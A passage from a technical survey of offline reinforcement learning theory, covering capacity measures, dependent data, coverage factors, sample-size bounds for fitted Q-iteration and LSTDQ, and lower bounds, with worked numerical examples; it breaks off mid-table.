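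Antos and colleagues therefore measure how complicated the boundaries between greedy actions can be. They use a class $\mathcal F$ of functions of the state, with one function from $\mathcal F$ for each action. The VC-crossing dimension $V_\times$ of $\mathcal F$ is the VC dimension of all sets of the form

$$\{x:\ f_1(x)\ge f_2(x)\},\qquad f_1,f_2\in\mathcal F.$$

A greedy policy divides the states into one region per action, and comparisons of this kind determine each region. The label function consists of pieces of $|\mathcal A|$ functions, one on each region. Its covering number is therefore at most a product, with one factor for the regions and one for the pieces. In their final bound, the effective dimension is

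$$V=3|\mathcal A|\,V_{+}+|\mathcal A|(|\mathcal A|-1)\,V_\times,$$

where $V_+$ is the pseudo-dimension of $\mathcal F$. The factor of 3 arises because the corrected Bellman loss involves a candidate function, an auxiliary function that estimates the noise, and the function in the labels.

For a linear class with $d_0$ state features, both dimensions equal $d_0$, so the effective dimension is $V=d_0|\mathcal A|(|\mathcal A|+2)$. With five features and four actions, the learner fits 20 weights and $V=120$.

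The pseudo-dimension never exceeds the crossing dimension, but it can be finite while the crossing dimension is infinite. To show this, Antos and colleagues construct a countable family of smooth, increasing functions on the interval from 0 to 1. The family contains pairs made up of a function and a copy with a very small ripple added. The ripple hardly affects the values, but it determines which of the two functions is larger at each point, and across the family these comparisons can produce any pattern. Antos and colleagues left open whether a finite pseudo-dimension is enough for policy iteration. Fitted Q-iteration avoids the problem because its labels contain the maximum value itself, which changes only slightly when the estimate changes slightly.

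### Data from one trajectory

Consecutive transitions of a single trajectory depend on each other, so 100,000 of them may carry much less information than 100,000 independent draws. How much less depends on how quickly this dependence fades. The mixing coefficient $\beta_m$ is the largest change that knowing the history makes to the probability of an event at least $m$ steps later, averaged over histories. Antos and colleagues assume that the states follow a stationary distribution and that the process mixes exponentially, $\beta_m\le\beta e^{-bm^\kappa}$ for some positive constants $\beta$, $b$ and $\kappa$.

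Their proof uses a blocking method due to Yu. It cuts the trajectory into $2m$ blocks of $k$ consecutive transitions and discards every second block. The gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent, and the proof replaces them with blocks that are exactly independent. For a class $\mathcal G$ of functions of a transition with values between $-B$ and $B$, the probability that some average differs from its expectation by more than $t$ is then at most

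$$16\,\mathbb E\big[N_1(t/8)\big]\,e^{-mt^2/(128B^2)}+2m\,\beta_{k+1},$$

where $N_1$ is the covering number of $\mathcal G$ for average distance on the data. For independent samples the exponent would contain the number of samples $n$ in place of the number of blocks $m$, and there would be no second term.

Suppose $\beta_m\le e^{-0.1m}$, so that the dependence halves about every seven steps. With 100,000 transitions and blocks of 125, the second term is 0.003, which is small enough. But only 400 blocks remain, so the dataset counts as only 400 independent samples in the bound. This is pessimistic because transitions within a block provide some separate information.

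After simplification, the estimation error in the theorem of Antos and colleagues is of order

$$\Big(\frac{(V\ln n+\ln(K/\delta))^{1+1/\kappa}}{n}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

Reusing the data over $K$ rounds again adds only a logarithmic dependence on $K$. Because of the fourth root, halving the error takes about 16 times as much data. They regard the fourth root as a weakness of the proof, and suggest that the method with a larger constant on the approximation error would give a square root. The constants are also very large. In the example with four actions and five features, with $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between 0 and 1, uniformly random actions and the mixing rate above, the estimation term falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible value, only after more than $10^{16}$ transitions. The theorem then multiplies this term by $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2=180$ and a coverage factor.

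If mixing is slower, so that $\beta_m$ falls only as a power of $m$, Antos and colleagues expect the error of their method to shrink only with the logarithm of the sample size. Dependence also greatly increases the sample sizes required by newer bounds. For data from a single trajectory that mixes, Lee and Ryu's sample sizes rise from $1/\epsilon^6$ to $1/\epsilon^{12}$ for the basic algorithm and from $1/\epsilon^4$ to $1/\epsilon^8$ for the normalized one. When the data consist of many separate trajectories, as in a study with many patients, the trajectories are independent and dependence occurs only within each one.

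### Neural networks, learned features and kernels

For networks with piecewise linear activations such as ReLU, Bartlett and colleagues proved in 2017 that the pseudo-dimension is of order $WL\log W$, where $W$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. With 10,000 weights in three layers, this is about 276,000, ignoring the constant factor. The pseudo-dimension can be much larger than the number of weights because changing a weight in an early layer also moves the points where later units switch on and off.

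*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* combines this with a bound for fitted Q-evaluation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value after $K$ rounds is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{1/2}}{(1-\gamma)^{3/2}}\Big(\sqrt{\beta_\mu}\,(2d_F^\pi+\epsilon)+\frac{2\gamma^{K/2}\bar C}{(1-\gamma)^{1/2}}\Big),$$

if the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{\bar C^4}{\epsilon^2}\Big(\ln\frac K\delta+V\ln\frac{\bar C^2}{\epsilon^2}+\ln V\Big).$$

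The coverage factor $\beta_\mu$ and the range $\bar C$ are the same as in the bound for fitted Q-iteration, and $d_F^\pi$ is the largest distance from the class to a backup under $\pi$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the leading factor is about 1,000, compared with two million for fitted Q-iteration. Other things equal, the bound for evaluating a policy to a given accuracy therefore requires about four million times fewer samples than the bound for finding a good one. The required sample size grows linearly with the capacity $V$, so replacing 20 linear features with the network above multiplies it by roughly 14,000. The guarantee is valid but useless for networks with more weights than samples, which often work in practice.

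The bound also assumes that the regression in each round finds the exact minimum. With a linear class, one matrix inversion finds it, but gradient descent on a neural network may not.

Learning features from a limited menu costs much less. Suppose the learner chooses one feature map from a finite set $\Phi$ and fits $d$ weights on top. The class is a union of $|\Phi|$ linear classes, so the logarithm of the covering number is at most

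$$\ln|\Phi|+d\ln(1+2M/\varepsilon).$$

In the running example, a million candidate feature maps raise the total from 198 to 212. Jiang and Xie note that the union of the maps' linear function classes is also Bellman complete when one of the maps makes the problem a linear MDP.

Several tasks can share the cost of choosing the features. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj (2025), in *Generalisation in Multi-Task Offline Q-Learning*, study $T$ tasks with $n$ samples each, one common feature map, and separate weights for each task from a finite set $\Psi$. Their bound for the average regression error contains

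$$\frac{\ln\big(|\Phi|\,|\Psi|^T\big)}{nT}=\frac{\ln|\Phi|}{nT}+\frac{\ln|\Psi|}{n}.$$

With more tasks, the first part shrinks, while every task still needs enough data to fit its own weights.

Kernel methods use infinitely many features, so their pseudo-dimension is usually infinite. They work because a penalty on the length of the weight vector suppresses most of these features. If $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the effective dimension is

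$$d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)=\sum_j\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}.$$

Directions with eigenvalues well above $\lambda$ count almost fully and those well below it count for almost nothing. With finitely many independent features, $d_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $d$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero. For fixed labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error of kernel ridge regression at the data points is at most

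$$\frac{\lambda\|f^*\|^2}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2d_{\text{eff}}(\lambda)}{n},$$

where the eigenvalues are those measured on the data. If $\sigma_j=1/j^2$, the effective dimension is 49 at $\lambda=0.001$ and 157 at $\lambda=0.0001$. With unit noise, a target of norm 1 and 100,000 samples, the first choice gives an error of about 0.0007 and the second about 0.0016.

In fitted Q-iteration with kernels, the bound must again hold for all possible labels. The log covering number of the set of functions with bounded norm often grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, compared with only $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ for a linear class. The union over labels can then be the largest term in the bound, and the error guarantees typically shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. The functional-action paper uses this approach for both kernel ridge regression and a type of neural network.

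### When pseudo-dimension is not enough

A maximum-norm cover is the simplest tool for moving labels, but some useful function classes have no finite one. The class of functions that jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold $c$ has pseudo-dimension 1. Any two with different thresholds differ by 1 somewhere, so no finite list comes within $0.4$ of all of them in the maximum norm. Decision trees that choose their split points from the data, a common choice for fitted Q-iteration, have the same problem.

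Jiang and Xie write that their finite-class bounds extend to infinite classes with bounded maximum-norm covering numbers, but that the union over labels makes other capacity measures difficult to use. For evaluating a fixed policy, or for fitted Q-iteration with few actions, covers on the next states avoid this difficulty but add the term $V\ln|\mathcal A|$ when there is a maximum over actions. The bounds in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* accordingly use only the pseudo-dimension, although the stated sample size has no term for the number of actions. With very many actions, the pseudo-dimension is not enough, as the example with one action per subset shows, and bounds then rely on maximum-norm covers or a restricted policy class. When the labels come from greedy policies, the known argument requires the crossing dimension.

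The general question of which function classes allow learning from moving labels does not appear to be settled. Kausthubh and Bharadwaj use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can fit random noise, but their loss class varies only the fitted function and keeps the labels fixed. A bound that covers labels fitted to the same data needs a loss class that varies both.

For linear classes, the logarithm of the maximum-norm covering number is at most $d\ln(1+2M/\varepsilon)$ for any number of actions, and the crossing dimension equals the number of state features. Switching from one capacity measure to another changes the bound only by logarithmic factors for fitted Q-iteration and by a factor of about $|\mathcal A|$ for policy iteration.

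## Turning regression error into a bound on the policy

The regression bounds in the previous section control the average squared error over the data, but the user of a fixed dataset needs to know how far the estimated value of a policy is from its true value, or how much value a learned policy loses. For a Bellman complete class, Jiang and Xie bound these errors by combining an exact identity for the value error, a change of distribution that introduces a coverage factor, and a regression bound.

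### From Bellman error to value error

Let $f$ be any estimate of $Q^\pi$, and let $J_f(\pi)=\mathbb E[f(s_0,\pi)]$ be the value that it implies for the policy. The discounted occupancy of $\pi$,

$$d^\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(s_t=s,a_t=a),$$

is the share of its discounted time that the policy spends at each pair. The error in the estimated value is then exactly

$$J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big].$$

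To see why, we can sum $\gamma^t\big(f(s_t,a_t)-r_t-\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big)$ over a trajectory of $\pi$. All the terms in $f$ cancel except the first, which leaves $f(s_0,a_0)$ minus the discounted return, and the mean of this is $J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)$. Given $(s_t,a_t)$, the mean of $r_t+\gamma f(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$ is $(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s_t,a_t)$, so the mean of the sum also equals the expected discounted sum of the Bellman errors $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ along the trajectory.

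Regression controls the Bellman error under the data distribution $\mu$, while the identity averages it under $d^\pi$. Suppose that the policy visits no pair more than $C_\pi$ times as often as the data contain it. The average of any nonnegative function under $d^\pi$ is then at most $C_\pi$ times its average under $\mu$, which gives the chain

$$
\begin{aligned}
|J_f(\pi)-J(\pi)|&\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\big| &&\text{(ignore signs)}\\
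&\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{d^\pi} &&\text{(root mean square)}\\
&\le\frac{\sqrt{C_\pi}}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-\mathcal T^\pi f\|_{\mu} &&\text{(coverage)}\\
&\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,d}{n}} &&\text{(regression)}.
\end{aligned}
$$

Only the regression step needs completeness, because it applies to the minimizer of the corrected Bellman residual. In that step, $d$ replaces the logarithm of the size of the class.

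The two-state example shows how much each step can loosen the bound. Take $\gamma=0.95$, $\theta=1$ and a start in the first state, so the estimated value is 1 and the true value is 0. The Bellman errors are $-0.9$ in the first state, where the policy spends 5% of its discounted time, and $0.1$ in the second. Their average, weighted by discounted time, is 0.05, and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the value error of 1. Taking absolute values before averaging raises the bound to 2.8, and using the root mean square instead raises it to 4.5. Changing to the data distribution, with a coverage factor of 1.9, raises it to 17.7. Most of this last increase occurs because half the data lie in the first state, where the error is large.

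The argument for fitted Q-evaluation is nearly the same, except that each function approximates the backup of the previous function rather than its own backup. Running $K$ rounds amounts to evaluating the policy over $K$ steps, which omits at most $\gamma^KV_{\max}$ of value. The data must then cover the policy's distribution at each step, not only the discounted mixture $d^\pi$.

### Policies that depend on the data

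To bound the loss of a learned policy, apply the identity twice, once to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and once to the greedy policy $\pi_f$. Since $\pi_f$ maximizes $f$ in every state, $J_f(\pi^*)\le J_f(\pi_f)$, and $\mathcal T^{\pi^*}f\le\mathcal Tf$ at every pair. Subtracting the two identities therefore gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_f)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb E_{d^{\pi^*}}\big[\mathcal Tf-f\big]+\mathbb E_{d^{\pi_f}}\big[f-\mathcal Tf\big]\Big).$$

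The data have to cover both $\pi^*$ and $\pi_f$. Covering $\pi^*$ is a natural requirement, since good behaviour cannot be learned from a dataset that contains none of it. But $\pi_f$ is random because it depends on the dataset, and it tends to choose overestimated actions, which are often those with little data. Theorists therefore require coverage of every policy that the class could produce, so that the condition does not depend on the draw of the data. Pessimistic methods, which penalize uncertain estimates, avoid this requirement.

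Fitted Q-iteration needs slightly more. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest regression error $\|f_k-\mathcal Tf_{k-1}\|_\mu$ over all rounds. If $C$ bounds the density ratio of a distribution $\nu$ to the data, then

$$\|f_k-Q^*\|_\nu\le\sqrt C\,\epsilon+\gamma\,\|f_{k-1}-Q^*\|_{\nu'}.$$

Here $\nu'$ is the distribution one step after $\nu$, when the agent takes the greedy action of $f_{k-1}$ or of $Q^*$, whichever function has the larger maximum in that state. Repeating this for $K$ rounds gives an error of at most $\sqrt C\epsilon/(1-\gamma)+\gamma^KV_{\max}$. Acting greedily on a function with this error multiplies it by $2/(1-\gamma)$, so

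$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{f_K})\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\sqrt C\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^KV_{\max}\Big).$$

Each round can bring in a different policy, so $C$ must bound the density ratio of every distribution that some sequence of policies can produce at some step. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, call these distributions admissible. They prove that, for a complete class $\mathcal F$ and enough rounds, fitted Q-iteration loses at most $\kappa V_{\max}$ with a sample size of order

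$$\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\kappa^2(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

All-policy coverage can be impossible. A tree with $H$ levels where every path ends in its own leaf has $|\mathcal A|^H$ leaves, and for each leaf some policy reaches it with certainty. No data distribution can give every leaf a probability above $|\mathcal A|^{-H}$, so $C$ is at least $|\mathcal A|^H$, or about a million for two actions and 20 levels. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) gives Go as a practical example, because for almost any position some policy can reach it, so even uniform data have a coefficient that grows with the number of positions. Chen and Jiang prove that without restrictions on the dynamics, no algorithm can learn from polynomially many samples, even with the most favorable data distribution.

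Linear MDPs are such a restriction. The state distribution of any policy is a linear combination of the $d$ components of $\psi$, so there are $d$ policies whose state distributions can be combined, with coefficients between $-1$ and 1, to give that of any other policy. Jiang and Xie note that drawing states from a mixture of these $d$ distributions and actions uniformly at random gives $C\le d|\mathcal A|$. With 20 features and four actions, $C$ is at most 80 for any number of states. This shows only that such data exist, and a given log may be distributed very differently.

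### The bound of Munos and Szepesvári

This style of analysis goes back to Munos (2003). Most earlier results used the largest error over all states, which least squares does not control. Munos used average errors, which requires a limit on how far a policy can shift the state distribution. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) extended the technique to infinite state spaces and to learning from a finite random sample.

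Their learner has a simulator and fits state values. In each round it draws $N$ states from a distribution $\mu$ and samples $M$ next states for every action. Its label for a state is the largest, over the actions, of the average reward plus discounted next value, and it then regresses on these labels. Starting from a distribution $\rho$ of interest, let $c(m)$ be the largest density ratio to $\mu$ that any sequence of $m$ policies can produce after $m$ steps. The coverage factor is

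$$C_{\rho,\mu}=(1-\gamma)^2\sum_{m\ge1}m\,\gamma^{m-1}c(m).$$

The weights add up to 1, so the factor is a weighted average of the $c(m)$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the average step $m$ under these weights is 19. The factor is finite if $c(m)$ grows more slowly than $\gamma^{-m}$, a condition that some deterministic systems meet.

If $\pi_K$ is the greedy policy after $K$ rounds and each regression minimizes squared error, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

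$$\|V^*-V^{\pi_K}\|_{\rho}\le\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{C_{\rho,\mu}}\;d_F+O\big(\gamma^KV_{\max}\big)+O\left(\Big(\frac{V_F\,\ell}{N}\Big)^{1/4}+\Big(\frac{\ell}{M}\Big)^{1/2}\right).$$

Here $V^*$ and $V^{\pi_K}$ are the state values of the optimal and the learned policy, $V_F$ is the pseudo-dimension of the class, and $\ell$ collects logarithms of $N$, $K$, $|\mathcal A|$ and $1/\delta$. The inherent Bellman error $d_F$ is infinite in the classic divergence examples, so the bound is vacuous there, as it should be. When $d_F$ is finite, its coefficient, excluding the coverage factor, is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$, which equals 180 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 19,800 at $\gamma=0.99$.

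A stronger assumption gives a bound that holds in every state. It requires that the density of the next state relative to $\mu$ never exceeds a constant $C_\mu$, for any current state and action. For example, if the state lies between 0 and 1, $\mu$ is uniform, and noise spreads the next state evenly over a window of width 0.1, then $C_\mu=10$. Less noise makes the constant larger, and if the system is deterministic, no finite constant exists.

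With the best choice of $N$ and $M$, the estimation error falls as $n^{-1/6}$ in the total number of samples $n$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Munos and Szepesvári identify two causes. Their regression analysis is the slow kind described in the previous section, and they need many next states per action because the maximum of several noisy averages overestimates the maximum of the true means. They expected action values to remove the second problem, since the maximum then lies inside the average that the regression estimates, and one next state per state-action pair is enough. The later analyses of fitted Q-iteration by Chen and Jiang and in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* use action values and a faster regression bound, and their estimation error falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

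### Measures of coverage

The density ratio takes no account of the function class. The chain above needs only to compare the Bellman errors of functions in the class under two distributions, so *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) uses the ratio

$$\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\|f-\mathcal Tf\|_\pi^2}{\|f-\mathcal Tf\|_\mu^2}.$$

With a complete linear class, every Bellman error is itself linear in the features, and the ratio has simple upper bounds in terms of feature averages. Let $\Sigma$ be the feature covariance matrix of the data, as before, and define

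$$\Sigma_\pi=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi\phi^\top],\qquad\bar\phi_\pi=\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\phi].$$

A one-step example helps to compare the measures. The action is a dose between 0 and 10, and the expected reward is linear in the dose. The features are $1/\sqrt2$ and $(\text{dose}-5)/(5\sqrt2)$, so the feature vector has length at most 1. Half the data have dose 4 and half have dose 6. The policy to evaluate gives dose 0 or 10 with equal probability.

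| Measure | Formula | Dose example |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | $\max_{s,a}\,d^\pi(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ | infinite |
| Smallest eigenvalue | $1/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ | 50 |
| Covariance ratio | $\lambda_{\max}\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma_\pi\Sigma^{-1/2}\big)$ | 25 |
| Mean feature | $\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi$ | 1 |

The mean-feature measure never exceeds the covariance ratio, which never exceeds the density ratio or $1/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$. Either of these last two can be the larger. With one-hot features, $1/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the inverse of the smallest state-action probability in the data, so it is at least $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ even when the data come from the policy itself and the density ratio is 1.

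The bounded density ratio condition works for any complete function class, including neural networks. But the ratio is infinite if the policy visits any state-action pair missing from the data, which is typical when the actions are continuous and the policy is deterministic. For estimating the value of a policy, the average of the squared ratio over the data can replace the maximum ratio. If a pair has probability 0.01 under the policy and 0.0001 in the data, the maximum is at least 100, while the average of the square is about 2 if the other ratios are near 1.

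No policy can have a covariance ratio above $1/\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$, so the smallest eigenvalue bounds the coverage of every policy at once. With a complete linear class, this gives the all-policy coverage that fitted Q-iteration needs, and a user can estimate the eigenvalue from the data alone. But the bound is never below $d$, and it depends on feature directions that no sensible policy would visit. Without completeness it guarantees nothing, as the lower bound of Wang and colleagues showed.

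The covariance ratio measures coverage only in the directions that the policy uses. A small value ensures that the Bellman error has a small mean square under $d^\pi$. Showing that $f$ is close to $Q^\pi$ on average over some distribution requires data that cover the policy's occupancy when it starts from that distribution. Over several steps, $\Sigma_\pi$ depends on the unknown dynamics, so a user cannot compute the ratio directly from the data.

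The mean feature is enough for estimating a policy's value, because the telescoping identity averages the errors, so those of opposite sign cancel. In the dose example, the policy's average reward is the height of the reward line at dose 5, which data at doses 4 and 6 determine well. With unit noise, the standard error of this average is $1/\sqrt n$, but the standard error of the difference between doses 10 and 0 is $10/\sqrt n$. Finding out which of these two doses is better therefore takes 100 times as much data for the same precision.

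Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, prove that mean-feature coverage is the right measure for this task. They study fitted Q-evaluation with a complete linear class and episodes of $H$ steps, and show that the error is of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{1+\chi^2}{N}},\qquad 1+\chi^2=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{\mu^\pi}[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_\mu[f^2]},$$

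where $N$ is the number of transitions and $\mu^\pi$ is an occupancy that gives more weight to early steps. For linear functions the supremum is the mean-feature measure with $\mu^\pi$ in place of $d^\pi$. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no other estimator can do much better. The features of the policy can also be estimated step by step with the same regression, so the error bound is computable from the data. The number of features $d$ does not appear in the leading term, because the estimator has to be accurate in only one direction.

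These measures take the worst case over the class, but an algorithm may never produce the worst function. *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* proves for a two-state model that the loss of the returned policy goes to zero even though the data leave out some actions and the worst-case error ratio over linear functions is infinite. The proof relies on a separate condition limiting how much errors can grow from one round to the next.

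### How many samples the bounds require

Let $\kappa$ be the tolerated error as a fraction of $V_{\max}$. Dropping constants and logarithms and solving the policy-evaluation bound for $n$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{C\,d}{(1-\gamma)^2\kappa^2}.$$

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $d=20$, the coverage factor is 5, and the user tolerates an error of 10% of the maximum value. At $\gamma=0.9$, $n$ is $100/(0.01\times0.01)$, or a million transitions. At $\gamma=0.99$, $n$ is 100 million, and the tolerated error grows from 1 unit of reward to 10. Keeping the error at 1 unit would take 10 billion transitions.

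| Task | Formula | $\gamma=0.9$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one policy | $Cd/((1-\gamma)^2\kappa^2)$ | $10^6$ | $10^8$ |
| Value of one policy, leading term without $d$ | $C/((1-\gamma)^2\kappa^2)$ | $5\times10^4$ | $5\times10^6$ |
| Good policy from fitted Q-iteration | $Cd/((1-\gamma)^4\kappa^2)$ | $10^8$ | $10^{12}$ |

The fitted Q-iteration row assumes that the coverage factor of 5 holds for all policies, which is much less likely than it holding for one. The formula without $d$ matches Duan and Wang's result with $H=1/(1-\gamma)$, but their theorem also requires $N$ to be at least of order $dH^3$. That is 20,000 at $H=10$ and 20 million at $H=100$, so this requirement determines the sample size at the longer horizon.

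The calculation is useful for comparing problems but too optimistic for planning a study. The previous section's running example also has 20 features and values up to 10, but its regression bound has a constant of 10 and its log covering number is about 200 instead of 20. Using both values raises the estimate from 1 million to 100 million.

Importance sampling reweights whole trajectories and needs no condition on the features. If the policy is at most $C_A$ times as likely as the logging policy to take any action, Jiang and Xie bound the error by $V_{\max}\sqrt{C_A^H/n}$ up to logarithms, where $n$ is the number of trajectories. With two actions and uniform logging, an error of 10% of $V_{\max}$ at $H=10$ takes about 100,000 trajectories, or a million steps, as many as the value-based bound requires, but at $H=100$ it would take about $10^{32}$ trajectories.

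### Coverage for LSTDQ without completeness

LSTDQ recovers $Q^\pi$ from unlimited data if $Q^\pi$ is linear and $A$ is invertible, even without completeness. Finite-sample bounds for this setting often depend on $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$, the inverse of the smallest singular value of $A$. This number is a poor measure of coverage because it changes when all features are multiplied by a constant and ignores where the episodes start. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a measure without these faults.

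Their bound comes from a short calculation. Let $\phi_0$ be the mean feature vector at the first step under $\pi$, so that the estimated value is $\phi_0^\top\hat\theta$. Since LSTDQ solves $\hat A\hat\theta=\hat b$ with sample averages,

$$\phi_0^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)=\phi_0^\top\hat A^{-1}\big(\hat b-\hat A\theta^*\big)=\phi_0^\top\hat A^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(s_i,a_i)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

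$$\varepsilon_i=r_i+\gamma Q^\pi(s_i',a_i')-Q^\pi(s_i,a_i),\qquad a_i'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_i').$$

By the Bellman equation, each $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero given $(s_i,a_i)$, whichever policy collected the data, and its size is at most $V_{\max}$. The covariance matrix of the average is therefore at most $V_{\max}^2\Sigma/n$. Replacing $\hat A$ with $A$, which is accurate for large $n$, bounds the variance of the error by $V_{\max}^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0/n$. Amortila and colleagues call

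$$C_\phi=(1-\gamma)^2\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\Sigma A^{-\top}\phi_0$$

the feature-dynamics coverage, and prove that for large enough $n$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\phi\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\text{terms that shrink faster than }\frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

The leading term has the same form as under completeness, without the factor $d$. The minimum $n$ and the faster-shrinking terms can still depend on $d$ and $1/\sigma_{\min}(A)$. A second theorem has no minimum $n$ and no faster-shrinking terms, and it holds for all starting distributions at once. It uses the coverage $\hat C_\phi$, which the user computes from the sample matrices, and has $d+\ln(1/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$.

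To interpret $C_\phi$, let $B=(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{\mathrm{cr}})^\top$. This matrix gives the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones, $\mathbb E[\phi(s',\pi)]\approx B\phi(s,a)$. If its spectral radius is below $1/\gamma$, then

$$C_\phi=m^\top\Sigma^{-1}m,\qquad m=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^tB^t\phi_0.$$

This is the mean-feature measure again, but with the features that the linear model predicts instead of those that the policy actually visits. The earlier measures follow as special cases:

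- Under Bellman completeness, the linear prediction is exact, so $m=\bar\phi_\pi$ and $C_\phi$ equals the mean-feature measure.
- With one-hot features, $B$ is the transition matrix of the policy, and $C_\phi$ is the average squared density ratio $\mathbb E_\mu[(d^\pi/\mu)^2]$.
- With state aggregation, $B$ contains the transition probabilities between groups, averaged over the data. $C_\phi$ is then the average squared density ratio in this smaller model, whose occupancy can differ from that of the real groups.

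Amortila and colleagues also show that $C_\phi$ is at most 1 under a weak on-policy condition. The condition requires that some linear function of the features is constant, that the spectral radius of $B$ is below $1/\gamma$, and that the mean feature vector is the same in the data, one step later and at the start. The three distributions themselves can differ. $C_\phi$ is never larger than the corresponding factor in an earlier bound by Perdomo and colleagues, and it can be arbitrarily smaller, because a nearly singular direction of $A$ increases it only if $\phi_0$ has a component along that direction.

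In the two-state example, $\Sigma=5/2$ and $A=(5-6\gamma)/2$. Starting in the first state gives $\phi_0=1$, so

$$C_\phi=\frac{10\,(1-\gamma)^2}{(5-6\gamma)^2}.$$

To give LSTDQ something to get wrong, add reward noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The true values are still zero.

| | $\gamma=0.83$ | $\gamma=0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Mean-feature measure | 1.3 | 1.5 |
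| Feature-dynamics coverage $C_\phi$ | about 720 | about 0.05 |
| Standard error of the value, a million transitions | $0.16\,\sigma$ | $0.0045\,\sigma$ |

The density ratio and the mean-feature measure are small at both discounts and barely differ between an easy problem and a hard one. Both measure coverage under the true dynamics, but the fitted dynamics are wrong because the class is not complete. The linear model predicts that the feature grows by 20% at every step, but it actually stays at 2 after the first step. At $\gamma=0.83$, discounting almost exactly offsets the predicted growth, and the predicted mean feature is 42.5 instead of 1.83. At $\gamma=0.95$, the sum in the formula for $m$ diverges, as does fitted Q-evaluation, but $A$ is far enough from zero for LSTDQ to be accurate.

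With only 10,000 transitions at $\gamma=0.83$, the random split of the data between the two states moves the estimate of $A$ by about 0.007 in either direction, while the true value of $A$ is 0.01. Within that range, $\hat C_\phi$ runs from about 260 to 6,600. The data-dependent bound is still valid, but its error estimate would vary widely from one dataset to the next.

A small $C_\phi$ says nothing about whether $Q^\pi$ is linear. Amortila and colleagues show that the LSTDQ value is, with unlimited data, a weighted average of the rewards,

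$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_\mu[w\,r],\qquad w(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\phi_0^\top A^{-1}\phi(s,a),$$

and that $C_\phi$ is the average of $w^2$. The ideal weights are the density ratios, which at $\gamma=0.95$ are 0.1 for the first state and 1.9 for the second. The LSTDQ weights are $-0.14$ and $-0.29$. They give the right value whenever $Q^\pi$ is linear in the feature, but suppose that the second state pays a reward of 1 at every step, which no multiple of the feature can represent. The true value from the first state is then 19, and LSTDQ converges to $-2.9$.

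## Why realizable features can fail on a fixed dataset

LSTDQ can recover $Q^\pi$ without Bellman completeness, but its coverage factor can be enormous even when the data cover all the features. Ordinary regression needs only feature coverage and realizability, meaning that the target is linear in the features. Several lower bounds prove that no algorithm can learn efficiently from a fixed dataset under these two conditions alone, and some hold under much stronger conditions.

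Each proof describes a set of problems that all meet the conditions but have different right answers, then shows that a dataset of moderate size looks almost the same whichever problem produced it.

### Errors that grow at every step

The exponential lower bound of Wang and colleagues, for episodes of $H$ steps, holds even when $Q^\pi$ is linear for every policy and the feature covariance matrix of the data is $I/d$ at every step, which is the best possible.

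Let $m=d/2$, and let $e_1,\dots,e_d$ be orthogonal unit vectors. Every step $h$ has $m$ ordinary states and one special state:

| | Ordinary state $i$ | Special state |
|---|---|---|
| Features of action 1 | $e_i$ | $(e_1+\dots+e_m)/\sqrt m$ |
| Features of action 2 | $e_{m+i}$ | the same |
| Next state after action 1 | special | special |
| Next state after action 2 | ordinary state $i$ | special |
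| Reward before the last step | 0 | $r_0(\sqrt m-1)\,m^{(H-h)/2}$ |
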